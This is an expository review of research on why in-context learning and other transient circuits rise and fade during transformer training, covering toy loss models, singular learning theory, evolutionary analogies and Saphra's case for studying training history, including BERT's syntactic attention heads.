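CIWL does not need ICL as a scaffold in this network. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous position throughout training on the ordinary data, ICL never formed, but CIWL still developed on nearly its usual schedule.

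Lucky starting weights also don't explain why ICL forms. Near its peak, ICL relied on three first-layer heads. When the researchers disabled those heads and retrained from the same starting weights, ICL still formed, but slightly later.

Singh and colleagues call the influence of a later strategy on an earlier one "backwards hysteresis". CIWL can influence ICL in this way because it is already developing when ICL appears, and is later only in the sense that it becomes dominant later.

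### Useful, on the way and fast

The experiments led Singh and colleagues to three conditions for the transient appearance of ICL.

- **Useful:** ICL lowers the loss on the training data. The design of the task guarantees this, since each input includes an example of the query character.
- **On the way:** ICL lies close to the path that the network takes toward CIWL. The borrowed weights are the main evidence.
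- **Fast:** CIWL forms slowly enough for ICL to appear first. When the researchers cut the training set to 1,600 characters with five drawings each, ICL did not emerge, probably because the network learned the fixed labels too quickly.

They then put these conditions into a loss function simple enough to simulate. It describes each strategy as a circuit with three parts, each represented by a vector. Vector **a** stands for the first-layer part of ICL and **d** for the first-layer part of CIWL, while **b** and **c** stand for the second-layer parts that both strategies use. Stars mark the correct values:

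L = (‖**a**\*⊗**b**\*⊗**c**\* − **a**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² + μ₁) × ‖**d**\*⊗**b**\*⊗**c**\* − **d**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² + α‖**a**⊗**d**‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a circuit works only when all three of its parts fit together. The first pair of bars contains the error of ICL, and the constant μ₁ is added to it so that even perfect ICL leaves some loss. The next factor is the error of CIWL. The two factors are multiplied because either strategy can solve the task, and shrinking either factor shrinks the product. The last term penalizes the network for having both **a** and **d**, because a first-layer head cannot give its full attention to both the previous position and the current one.

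In the simulation, **a**, **b** and **c** had 20 entries each and **d** had 160. Longer vectors take longer to learn, which makes CIWL the slow strategy. Both μ₁ and α were 0.1, and the vectors started at random values. If we scale each strategy's error to 1 when it is absent and 0 when it is complete, the loss in four simple cases is:

| Strategies present | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | (1 + 0.1) × 1 = 1.1 |
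| ICL only | (0 + 0.1) × 1 = 0.1 |
| Both | (0 + 0.1) × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| CIWL only | (1 + 0.1) × 0 = 0 |

Learning ICL removes ten-elevenths of the loss, so gradient descent has every reason to build it. A short calculation also shows why it doesn't last. Suppose **b** and **c** are already correct, and let s and t be the fractions of **a**\* and **d**\* that the network has learned. The loss becomes

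L = ((1 − s)² + μ₁)(1 − t)² + αs²t²

When ICL is complete and CIWL is absent (s = 1, t = 0), the slope of the loss with respect to t is −2μ₁, or −0.2, so **d** starts to grow. Once it does, the slope with respect to s becomes 2αt², which is positive, so **a** starts to shrink. The loss falls the whole way from ICL to CIWL. If μ₁ is zero, both slopes are zero at the starting point, so ICL persists.

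The full simulation behaved this way for most of 12 random starts, though in some the vectors never left the initial plateau. Much of its agreement with the real network was built in, because the researchers chose which strategy would be slower and which would be better in the end. But they had not planned for CIWL to get slightly worse just as ICL neared completion, as it did in the simulation. When they went back to the transformer's loss curves, they found the same brief setback.

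### Data that makes in-context learning last

According to the toy model, ICL should persist if it is the faster strategy and no worse than CIWL in the long run. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for what made ICL worse. ICL has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, and that drawing changes from one input to the next, while CIWL matches the query to a label that never changes.

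They removed this disadvantage by making the matching example the same drawing as the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the training set, so CIWL was no harder to learn than before. ICL appeared and stayed, and accuracy on the Flip test converged to 100%. In a 12-layer network like those used in 2023, ICL also showed no sign of declining with matched drawings. This is weaker evidence, because the larger network had not fully lost ICL by the end of its run even without matched drawings.

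The matched drawings are better evidence for the account than L2 regularization is. L2 regularization changes what training minimizes, and Singh and colleagues tried it in 2023 with no mechanism in mind beyond an analogy with grokking. They derived the change to the drawings from a specific claim about why ICL fades, and if ICL had faded anyway, that would have been evidence against the claim.

### An origin claim can be true and incomplete

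ICL arose in the small network because it lowered the loss. The Flip test shows that when ICL was at its height, the network's answers followed the pairings in the input, so ICL was also producing most of the network's correct answers on training sequences.

But the benefit of ICL cannot be the whole explanation, because ICL was at least as beneficial on the data that only it could solve, yet it formed much more slowly there. On the ordinary data, training on fixed labels also encouraged second-layer heads that match and copy, and ICL could use them. In the kind of comparison that Orzack and Sober proposed, a model based only on the benefit of ICL makes the wrong prediction, and adding the shared circuitry corrects it.

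An adaptationist can reply that gradient descent also built the shared circuitry, and did so because that circuitry lowered the loss. This is fair, since the experiments show only gradient descent at work. But they are evidence against explaining a structure by its own usefulness alone, as if each structure had been selected separately. Frank's version of the comparison with natural selection already implies this, because the effect of changing one part depends on the state of all the others.

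The claim that ICL would persist is weaker. It is false on the ordinary data, even though the task, the objective and the usefulness of the examples never changed, but it appears to be true with matched drawings. ICL is useful at its peak in both cases, so we can't use that to predict whether it will persist in a given run. We would need to know what else the network could learn, how quickly, and how low the loss would eventually be.

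### Larger networks and language models

It is less clear how often strategies help each other outside this small network, whose behavior was somewhat fragile. ICL appeared with only one of the three position-encoding methods the researchers tried. When they added feed-forward layers and used five drawings of each character, ICL faded and later came back, which made it hard to say how the network would eventually behave.

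The rise and fall itself is well supported. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the Omniglot experiment for 40 million steps without weight decay. ICL again rose early and declined gradually as IWL improved. Networks that reused layers, by applying the same ones repeatedly or by growing deeper from copies, kept more of their ICL than an ordinary 12-layer network.

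The need for help from another strategy looks less general. On data that only ICL could solve, all four designs that Kapl and colleagues tested reached almost 100% within a million steps, or 32 million sequences. Their inputs contained eight examples instead of two, and their peak learning rate was 30 times higher, so the results do not contradict those from the two-layer network, but they show that ICL can form on its own under other conditions. Kapl and colleagues did not test whether a partly formed CIWL circuit would have sped it up.

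Theory suggests that a rival can also be purely a hindrance. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyzed a simplified two-layer transformer that can answer from the input or from a memorized link between items. The memorized link forms first and answers every query it can, which leaves ICL to learn from the remainder. They proved that the gradient for ICL then shrinks to about

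f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

of its original size. Here f_r is the share of queries about rare items that the network cannot memorize, and f_v is the share of queries about common items whose partner differs from the usual one. If both are 10%, ICL receives only 19% of the gradient it would otherwise get.

The memorized link in this model runs directly from the query to the answer and uses none of the ICL circuit, so it has no parts that the ICL circuit could reuse. Musat and colleagues studied a three-layer transformer that could build an induction circuit from any two of its layers. They found cooperation between two circuits that shared a component, and competition between circuits that used the same layers differently. Both results fit Singh and colleagues' explanation that strategies help each other through shared parts.

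Language models also reuse parts, though the evidence is mostly observational. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found heads that began as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, which pass on a representation of the task shown in the examples. They saw no heads change in the opposite direction. The early role might help the later one form, but Yin and Steinhardt note that such heads may perform both functions. They suggest removing induction heads during training to find out.

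A model can also keep a function while the heads that perform it change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction in three open language models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Induction appeared early, after about 6 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in one model and 10 billion in another, but the heads that performed it changed during training. In the two-layer network, by contrast, the second-layer heads stayed while the strategy changed. In either case, following a single head through training would give a misleading history.

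In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found repeated reversals in large language models, which have not shown the single clean rise and fall of ICL seen in the Omniglot networks. One of their tests gives a model simple sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer is not 4. The open model OLMo3-32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may decide which dominates.

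## The view that the preferred solution depends on the data and the length of training

A statistician with ten noisy measurements will often fit a straight line, because a more elaborate curve would mostly follow the noise. With ten thousand measurements from the same source, the elaborate curve may be the better choice by the same standard, because there are enough data to justify the extra detail. Several accounts of transient structures apply this reasoning to neural networks. If the best available solution changes as a network sees more data, an explanation based on selection should predict a reversal, and one principle can account for both the structure that fades and the one that replaces it.

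### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear regression. Each training sequence contained 16 input-output pairs. Each input was a list of eight random numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight coefficients in the sum stayed the same throughout a sequence, so the network could estimate them from the earlier pairs and use them to predict the next output. Before training, Carroll and colleagues drew M random sets of coefficients, which they call tasks, and they built every training sequence from one of them.

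Ridge regression is a general solution to this problem. It fits coefficients to the earlier pairs while penalizing large ones. It does not use the list of training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones. The specialized solution, dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), compares the pairs with each of the M training tasks and averages the tasks' coefficients, giving more weight to tasks that fit better. It has the lowest possible expected error on the training tasks but does worse than ridge regression on tasks outside the list.

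The difference is easier to see with one coefficient instead of eight. Suppose the only training tasks have coefficients of 1 and 3, and the first pair has an input of 1 and an output of 1.3. At the noise level in these experiments, dMMSE estimates the coefficient at 1.00, because an output of 1.3 would be very unlikely if the coefficient were 3. Ridge regression estimates 1.16. If a new task has a coefficient of 2.2, the ridge regression estimate gets closer to 2.2 as pairs accumulate, while the dMMSE estimate settles on 3, the nearer of the two training coefficients.

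Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps without weight decay. They used a different number of tasks in each run, from 1 to 32,768, but the same starting weights.

| Number of training tasks (M) | Course of training | Finished network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | Mostly straight to the specialized solution | Specialized |
| 16 to 128 | Toward ridge regression, then away from it | Specialized |
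| 182 and 256 | Toward ridge regression, then partly away | In between |
| 362 or more | Toward ridge regression | General |

The detour, called transient ridge, is visible in the model's error on new tasks, which first falls toward that of ridge regression and then rises to that of dMMSE. The turning point came later when there were more tasks to learn, at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128.

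Carroll and colleagues also looked for the detour in the networks' behavior on a task that all the training sets shared. They collected the outputs of every checkpoint from every run and applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. The second of these directions roughly separated ridge regression from dMMSE, although the analysis included neither. As M increased toward the upper end of the detour range, the runs' paths bent further toward ridge regression on their way to dMMSE. This method can produce curved paths even from random motion, so Carroll and colleagues trust the bend only because the error on new tasks changes direction at the same time.

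### Loss against complexity

The detour is puzzling because dMMSE has the lower training loss from start to finish. To explain it, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many different weight settings can give the same outputs. The result concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns every setting of the weights a probability that depends on how well it explains the data. The total probability of the settings around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy. For large amounts of data,

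F ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

Here n is the number of examples, the loss is the average per example, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. A solution has a higher λ when its weights must be set more precisely, so that fewer small changes to them leave it working. We can think of λ as the number of parameters that the solution effectively uses.

The solution with the lower free energy has the higher probability. Suppose the specialized solution has a loss that is lower by Δℓ and a complexity that is higher by Δλ. Its free energy minus that of the general solution is then

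Δλ × log n − n × Δℓ

Bayesian inference prefers the general solution as long as this difference is positive. The preference switches when the two terms are equal, at n / log n = Δλ / Δℓ. With a loss gap Δℓ of 0.01 and a complexity gap Δλ of 20, n / log n must be 2,000, so the switch comes near n = 19,800.

| Examples (n) | Gain from lower loss (0.01 × n) | Cost of complexity (20 × log n) | Preferred solution |
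|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | General |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | General |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | Specialized |

Ten times as many examples multiply the gain by ten but add only 46 to the complexity penalty. Each solution's loss and complexity stay the same throughout the table, and only the amount of data changes. Halving the loss gap from 0.01 to 0.005 more than doubles the number of examples at which the switch occurs, to about n = 42,600.

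The number of tasks, M, affects both gaps. As M grows, ridge regression comes closer to the best possible loss on the training tasks, which shrinks Δℓ. The specialized solution must also store more tasks, which should increase Δλ. Both changes delay the switch. With very few tasks, the specialized solution should have lower loss and lower complexity, so the general solution never has an advantage and there is no detour.

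Carroll and colleagues checked these trends and found that the loss gap shrank as expected. To estimate λ, they sampled weights near those of each trained network and measured how much the loss rose on average. Among the specialized networks, λ increased with M and overtook its value for the ridge networks at about the point where the detours began. Above 32 tasks, however, λ unexpectedly stopped increasing. They suspect that the networks trained on more tasks only partly reached the specialized solution. They also could not measure λ for a specialized solution at high M, because no network reached one.

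The formula therefore predicts the correct order of events, but Carroll and colleagues did not use it to calculate when any network would switch. That would require a further assumption, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference and a training step is not equivalent to one more example. They propose only that a similar, as yet undiscovered principle governs training.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) went further in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which predicts the outputs of networks throughout training. Their approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behavior as the best response to the available data under certain limits. They treat a network's output as a weighted average of the outputs of a generalizing predictor and a memorizing one. In linear regression these are again ridge regression and dMMSE. The weight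 on the memorizing predictor is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these complexities by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and counting the bits. The memorizing predictor's file includes the training tasks, so it grows with the number of tasks. The network mostly generalizes when η is negative and mostly memorizes when η is positive.

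That leaves three free parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to outputs from some combinations of training length and number of tasks, then tested the formula on other combinations. They did this for 72 configurations of three kinds of problem, with 11 training runs in each. In linear regression, the formula's predictions matched the transformers' outputs with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

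### Networks that never leave the general solution

Because n grows faster than log n, the free-energy formula implies that every network trained on a finite number of tasks should eventually specialize. But Carroll and colleagues found that networks trained on 362 or more tasks did not specialize, and they do not settle why.

Those networks may have needed more training, although with 362 tasks, the error on new tasks reached its lowest point at step 28,300, and the network then had more than 120,000 steps in which to specialize. The network may also have lacked the capacity to store the tasks. Smaller networks stopped specializing at slightly lower numbers of tasks, which fits this explanation, but 362 tasks amount to only 2,896 coefficients, and the network had 2.65 million weights. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that the weights may become harder to change late in training, or that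 gradient descent may depart from Bayesian inference here.

The results from Wurgaft and colleagues favor the first possibility. In some networks that seemed to have settled on the general solution, the outputs were still getting closer to those of both predictors, and seemed to be approaching the memorizing one faster. If this continued, the networks would switch to the memorizing solution after a very long time. The evidence is mixed, though, because some other runs leveled off before fully memorizing, which the formula does not allow for. Gradually lowering the learning rate could bring runs closer to the predicted course.

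In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found signs of a capacity limit on a different problem. They generated each training sequence from one of K Markov chains, each defined by a table of probabilities for which of ten states comes next, given the current one. A network can predict the next state by using what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. This method uses an induction head and works for any chain. The network can also memorize the K tables and identify which one produced the sequence.

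With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized and never developed an induction head. With more, the induction head formed first and memorization replaced it later. The delay before memorization grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so each halving of the distance to 7,000 made the delay about four times as long. By this estimate, the network would never memorize with more than 7,000 chains.

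Gibson and colleagues extrapolated this limit from the runs that did switch. As a check, they counted the chains the networks had memorized, which gave a limit of about 5,000. They also built a stripped-down version of the memorizing circuit and varied its size. Removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions lowered the limit tenfold, which supports the idea that capacity sets the limit.

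If they are right, the persistence of the general solution is consistent with the tradeoff between loss and complexity. A network that cannot store the chains has no specialized solution with a lower loss, so it keeps the general one. This explanation applies less clearly to the regression networks, which had far more weights yet stopped specializing at a few hundred tasks.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a second gap. The two main terms of the formula do not cover grokking, in which a simpler solution with the same training loss replaces memorization. More data can only change which solution the formula favors from a simple one to a complex one with a lower loss. When the losses are equal, the formula favors the simpler solution from the start, so it cannot explain why the network memorizes first. Carroll and colleagues suggest that smaller terms omitted from the formula could account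 for this. Alternatively, networks may begin with whatever they can learn quickly, which need not be the simplest solution.

### Stable environments and reliable cues

In the problems discussed so far, the correct answers stayed the same throughout training, but Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) let them change in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*. They took their hypothesis from research on plasticity, the capacity of a single genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet and tail spine if they detect chemicals from predators, and save the energy if they do not. Biologists expect selection to favor plasticity when conditions vary and reliable cues are available, and to favor fixed traits when conditions are stable.

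In the comparison, a network's weights correspond to the genotype, in-context learning (ICL) to plasticity, and in-weights learning (IWL) to a fixed trait. Environmental stability is how little the correct answers change between training steps, and cue reliability is how accurately the examples in the input indicate those answers. Ku and colleagues varied both stability and reliability on two problems.

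| | Omniglot characters | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|
| What the network predicts | Which of two labels a drawn character has | The height of a wave at a given point |
| Examples in the input | Two labeled drawings, one of the same character | Ten points on the wave |
| How stability falls | Characters' labels flip more often | The wave's size and position change more |
| How reliability falls | More of the examples have the wrong label | The points contain more noise |

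They tested which strategy a network was using by giving it examples that contradicted the current correct answers and measuring whether its output was closer to the answers the examples implied or the ones it had learned in training. This test counts any stored answer as IWL, so it would not distinguish pure recall from the hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues found in their two-layer network.

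After 50,000 steps, the networks mostly followed the pattern from biology. Stable environments led to IWL, and changing environments with reliable examples led to ICL. One of the paper's subheadings reverses the first result, but the text and data clearly support the version given here. On the Omniglot problem, cue reliability largely determined the outcome unless the labels were very stable.

The networks also changed strategy during training. With fully stable Omniglot labels, they began with ICL and moved toward IWL, but with moderately stable sine waves, they began with IWL and later switched to ICL if the examples were reliable.

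Ku and colleagues compare the first reversal to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that once needed an environmental trigger comes to develop without it. The biologist Conrad Waddington demonstrated this in fruit flies in 1953. He exposed pupae to heat, which caused some to develop wings without the usual crossveins, and bred only from those flies. Eventually he had a line that developed such wings without the heat. Similarly, the network at first needs the examples to produce the right label and later produces it regardless of them.

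Ku and colleagues make clear that the comparison describes what happens but does not explain how. It also covers only one of their two reversals, since the networks trained on sine waves became more dependent on cues. They also raise the possibility that early ICL may help IWL form, much as plasticity can keep a population alive in new conditions until selection fixes a suitable trait. They did not test this, and ICL was not a scaffold in the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues.

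The networks kept using ICL even when the Omniglot labels never changed and the examples were always correct. Biologists, by contrast, expect organisms to lose plasticity in a stable environment because maintaining it has disadvantages. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining ICL has almost no disadvantage for a network, or that IWL is too hard to learn. Training may also have been too short for ICL to fade. Their runs covered 6.4 million sequences, whereas ICL in the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues peaked only after about 16 million, although the experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of labels.

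Ku and colleagues attribute the opposite directions of the two reversals to acquisition cost, meaning how hard each strategy is to learn. On the Omniglot problem, IWL requires memorizing the labels of 1,623 characters, while ICL only requires finding the matching drawing and copying its label. With sine waves, IWL needs to store only one curve, while ICL has to fit a new curve to ten points. They measured how hard a strategy was to learn by training a network where only that strategy worked and adding up its loss over the whole run. By this measure, ICL was easier for Omniglot and IWL was easier for sine waves, and in both cases the networks started with the easier strategy. With only two problems, though, the match could be a coincidence.

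### How often the network has seen each item

How hard a solution is to learn can also vary within a single training set, because some items appear far more often than others. In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simple model with two predictors and a gate that sets how much each one contributes for a given input. The in-weights predictor stores a separate answer for every item. The in-context predictor copies labels from the examples, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query.

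The in-weights predictor improves on an item each time that item appears. If there are C possible labels and the item has appeared N times, a good predictor's expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most about

((C − 1) / 2) × (log N / N)

The in-context predictor cannot improve indefinitely, because it always gives some weight to irrelevant examples. Suppose there are ten labels, each item always has the same label, and irrelevant examples keep the in-context loss at 0.05 or more. The in-weights loss is at most about 0.21 after an item has appeared 100 times, and at most about 0.03 after 1,000. This upper limit drops below 0.05 at about 570 appearances, and by then the gate should favor the stored answer. An item that appears a hundred times less often takes a hundred times as long to reach that point, so ICL should last longer for rare items.

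Chan and colleagues use the concept of regret to show that this explanation does not require the network to know which predictor will do better on inputs it has not seen. A learner's regret is its total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor, chosen in hindsight. For suitable problems, many gradient-based methods guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the average regret per example shrinks toward zero. Each new example also tests the network on unseen input, because the network makes its prediction before learning from that example. A gate that responds only to past losses will therefore come to favor the predictor that does better on new inputs.

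The proof applies to the simple model, in which the predictors learn separately and the gate's choice is an easy problem for gradient descent. In a transformer, the strategies can share parts, as Singh and colleagues showed experimentally. Chan and colleagues therefore trained transformers on Omniglot with 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones. ICL never appeared for the common characters, but for the rare ones it appeared and then faded, as the theory suggests.

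They also tried to produce the effect in a language model, Google's Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where people live, including one whose answer was that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then told both the original and fine-tuned models that Kaitlyn lived in an invented city and asked where she lived. The original model answered with the invented city, but the fine-tuned model answered Kingston. For several of the other names, the fine-tuned model still used the information in the prompt. This shows that memorized facts can override a prompt in a language model, but the test was very small, and making a model memorize a few answers is unlike ordinary training.

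Their theory explains why ICL fades when IWL eventually does better, but it doesn't cover cases where both strategies could in principle do equally well, as in the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues. Chan and colleagues found examples in which ICL persisted under such conditions, and they suggest that the outcome may depend on how well each strategy performs partway through training.

### Whether the theory could fit any curve

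These accounts explain reversals with some combination of how well a solution does in the end, how complex it is, and how hard it is to learn. A researcher who can choose all three after seeing the results can explain any outcome. They can say that ICL faded because it was easy to learn but worse in the end, that it appeared late because it was hard to learn but better, or that it persisted because the two strategies were equally good or the alternative was too hard to learn. Ku and colleagues explain their exception in much this way, so their explanation looks as if it was chosen to fit the result.

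Carroll and colleagues measure complexity by how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, while Wurgaft and colleagues measure it by the size of a compressed file. Only the first measure depends on the network's architecture, so the two could rank the same pair of solutions differently.

Wurgaft and colleagues report that their measure failed in three of their classification configurations. When there were few items to memorize, the compressed files for the memorizing and generalizing predictors were about the same size. The formula therefore predicted little preference for memorizing, but the transformers memorized anyway. To get a good fit, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in those configurations. They disclose this and call it a heuristic, but it is the kind of adjustment that the objection is about.

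The best reply is to look at predictions that the researchers could not adjust afterward. One comes from the same formula. Setting η to zero and solving for N gives the step at which a network should switch from generalizing to memorizing:

N = [(K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2 / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, and doubling the expression in brackets would make the switch happen four times as late. Adding tasks increases the complexity gap and reduces the loss gap, so the switching time should grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on a problem in which the network sees balls drawn from one of many urns and predicts the next draw. The switching times did grow faster than the number of urns, and most were close to the predicted values, but the last two were later than predicted.

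To test whether networks first learn the solution that is easier to acquire, Ku and colleagues reduced the number of Omniglot characters. If networks start with ICL because there are so many labels to memorize, they should start with IWL when there are fewer. Seeing every one of 1,623 characters at least once takes about 12,900 random draws on average, compared with about 520 for 100 characters. With 100 characters, the networks did start with IWL and later switched to ICL, so Omniglot also produced the reversal previously seen only with sine waves. The later switch makes sense because the labels in this test were not quite fixed. Each flipped about once every 2,000 steps, so memorized labels went out of date.

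The evidence from noise is less clear. Chan and colleagues predict that making items harder to recognize should slow IWL and help ICL last. In an artificial classification problem, ICL faded at a moderate noise level and persisted at twice that level. This is fairly weak support, since earlier studies had already linked noisy inputs to ICL. On Omniglot, the prediction failed. Chan and colleagues estimated how well each strategy could do by training a separate network for each, on data that suited only that strategy. At the highest noise level, the IWL network never beat the ICL network, yet the ordinary transformer still lost ICL as they added training data. They call this their most surprising result. It counts against their theory, but it also shows that the theory is falsifiable.

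Gibson and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether learning speed matters in its own right. They slowed the formation of the induction head by shrinking the gradient for one part of its circuit, which left the network's calculations and the training data unchanged. The number of chains needed for the induction head to form roughly doubled from 94, which should not have happened if the final loss and complexity of the two solutions determined the outcome. When they sped up memorization by giving part of the network the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence, that number rose about tenfold. Near this threshold, whether the general solution appears at all depends on which circuit is ahead early in training, not only on which solution is better.

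## The view that a finished model cannot be explained without its history

If an early lead can decide which circuit a network learns, the finished network may have features that make sense only if we know what happened earlier in training. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, thinks researchers pay too little attention to this history in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks operate internally. Most interpretability studies examine only the last checkpoint of a run. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she compares this to explaining animals without evolution. Europeans once believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being a generous host. It is hard to see that the bird is being tricked without asking how the cuckoo's behavior evolved.

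A structure in a finished network may be a vestige, a by-product or a former scaffold. A researcher who examines only a single snapshot can easily mistake any of these for a working part.

Saphra describes nearly making a related mistake. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers from many random starts and found that the models formed clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that each cluster was a separate trap. But one cluster could have been an earlier stage of the other, in which case the slower runs would have caught up with more training. Checkpoints ruled this out for models near the center of either cluster, which became more firmly attached to their own cluster as training continued, although some other models did move to the better one.

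*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* builds on the criticism by classifying kinds of evidence. The prinia is an African bird whose eggs carry markings unique to each female. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage until the naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that they help the bird tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Later evidence supported him. Species that the parasites favor have more distinctive markings from one female to the next, which is a correlation among living birds. When such a species spreads to an island without parasites, it gradually loses its markings, which is closer to an experiment on the evolutionary process. Saphra wants the same variety of evidence for neural networks, including experiments that change the course of training.

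In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, extend the argument to AI research as a whole. They object to correcting a model's faults after training without asking why the faults developed. They treat a model as a snapshot of a process, and point out that an account of the process applies to every model it produces, while an account of one set of weights may apply to nothing else. An account of the process should eventually let researchers predict a model's properties from its training setup, intervene when a run goes wrong, and design training that reliably produces the properties they want. There is some progress on prediction. In an earlier study the paper cites, partly trained checkpoints of a large model predicted what it would memorize better than fully trained smaller models did.

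Biderman and her coauthors accept that engineers can improve models without studying their training history, and that urgent safety problems may need quick fixes. They also concede that a curve fitted to past training runs can accurately predict a property without explaining it. The dispute is therefore about which questions need history, and the answer depends on how far we can trust experiments on finished models.

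### When removing a part misleads

The usual experiment is to switch off a component and see what the model can no longer do. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron might handle French, but it might also interact strongly with other parts of the model, so that removing it disrupts them.

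An invented example shows how a vestige could cause this. Suppose most of a network gives the correct answer a lead of 2 points over its nearest rival. Head A, left over from early training, reduces the lead by 3. Head B, which developed later, adds 3 and cancels the effect of A.

| Heads switched off | Lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A | 5 |
| B | −1 |
| A and B | 2 |

Head B only compensates for head A. The network does equally well with both heads removed, but switching off B alone makes it answer wrongly, so B looks essential to the task.

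Removal can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a network needed a structure to learn a skill but no longer uses that structure, switching it off at the end of training has no effect. The researcher would conclude that the structure doesn't matter, which is true only of the finished network.

### Attention heads that follow syntax

The main test of Saphra's view concerns BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might connect "ugly" to "nests" and another "builds" to "nests". Earlier studies had found these heads in finished models and shown that removing them damaged the models more than removing other heads. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this pattern syntactic attention structure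 and ask whether models need it for grammar.

They measured the structure by using attention to guess which word each word depends on. For each type of relation, they chose the attention head that predicted it best and counted how often its strongest connection was correct. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, "These patients do respect themselves" is correct and the version ending in "himself" is not. The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

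Across 25 finished models that differed only in their random seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate with grammatical ability or with the loss. Someone who saw only this result might well have called the structure a by-product. But Saphra herself notes that its strength may have varied too little among these models for the differences to matter.

The training histories looked very different. In three new runs, the structure appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, during a steep fall in the loss. As it leveled off, the grammar score jumped. Chen and colleagues saw the same sequence when they replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, so the jumps were not an artifact of the scoring.

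One event can regularly precede another without causing it, so they also changed the training objective:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L_words is the ordinary error in predicting hidden words. The sum covers all pairs of grammatically related words, and γ(i, j) is the strongest attention between the two words from any head, summed over both directions. A positive λ penalizes this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs.

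| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar score | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the model's grammatical ability never jumped. Promoting the structure made both it and the jump appear earlier, in the same order. This is the best evidence that the two are connected, because if their timing had been a coincidence, changing when the structure appeared should not have moved the jump. But promoting the structure also raised the loss considerably, so more of it is not better for the model overall.

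The results fall short of showing that the structure is necessary for grammar. The suppressed models still scored well above 50%, and Chen and colleagues note that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the necessary information. The penalty also discourages every head from attending strongly to a word's grammatical partners, which could hurt performance on grammar even if specialized heads had no special role. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause might be something closely associated with the structure they measured.

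The argument about history has a further difficulty, because a model trained under the penalty to the end lacks the structure during both training and testing. Its poor grammar could mean that it needed the structure to learn, or only that a model needs the structure to answer the test questions, which would be a fact about the finished model alone.

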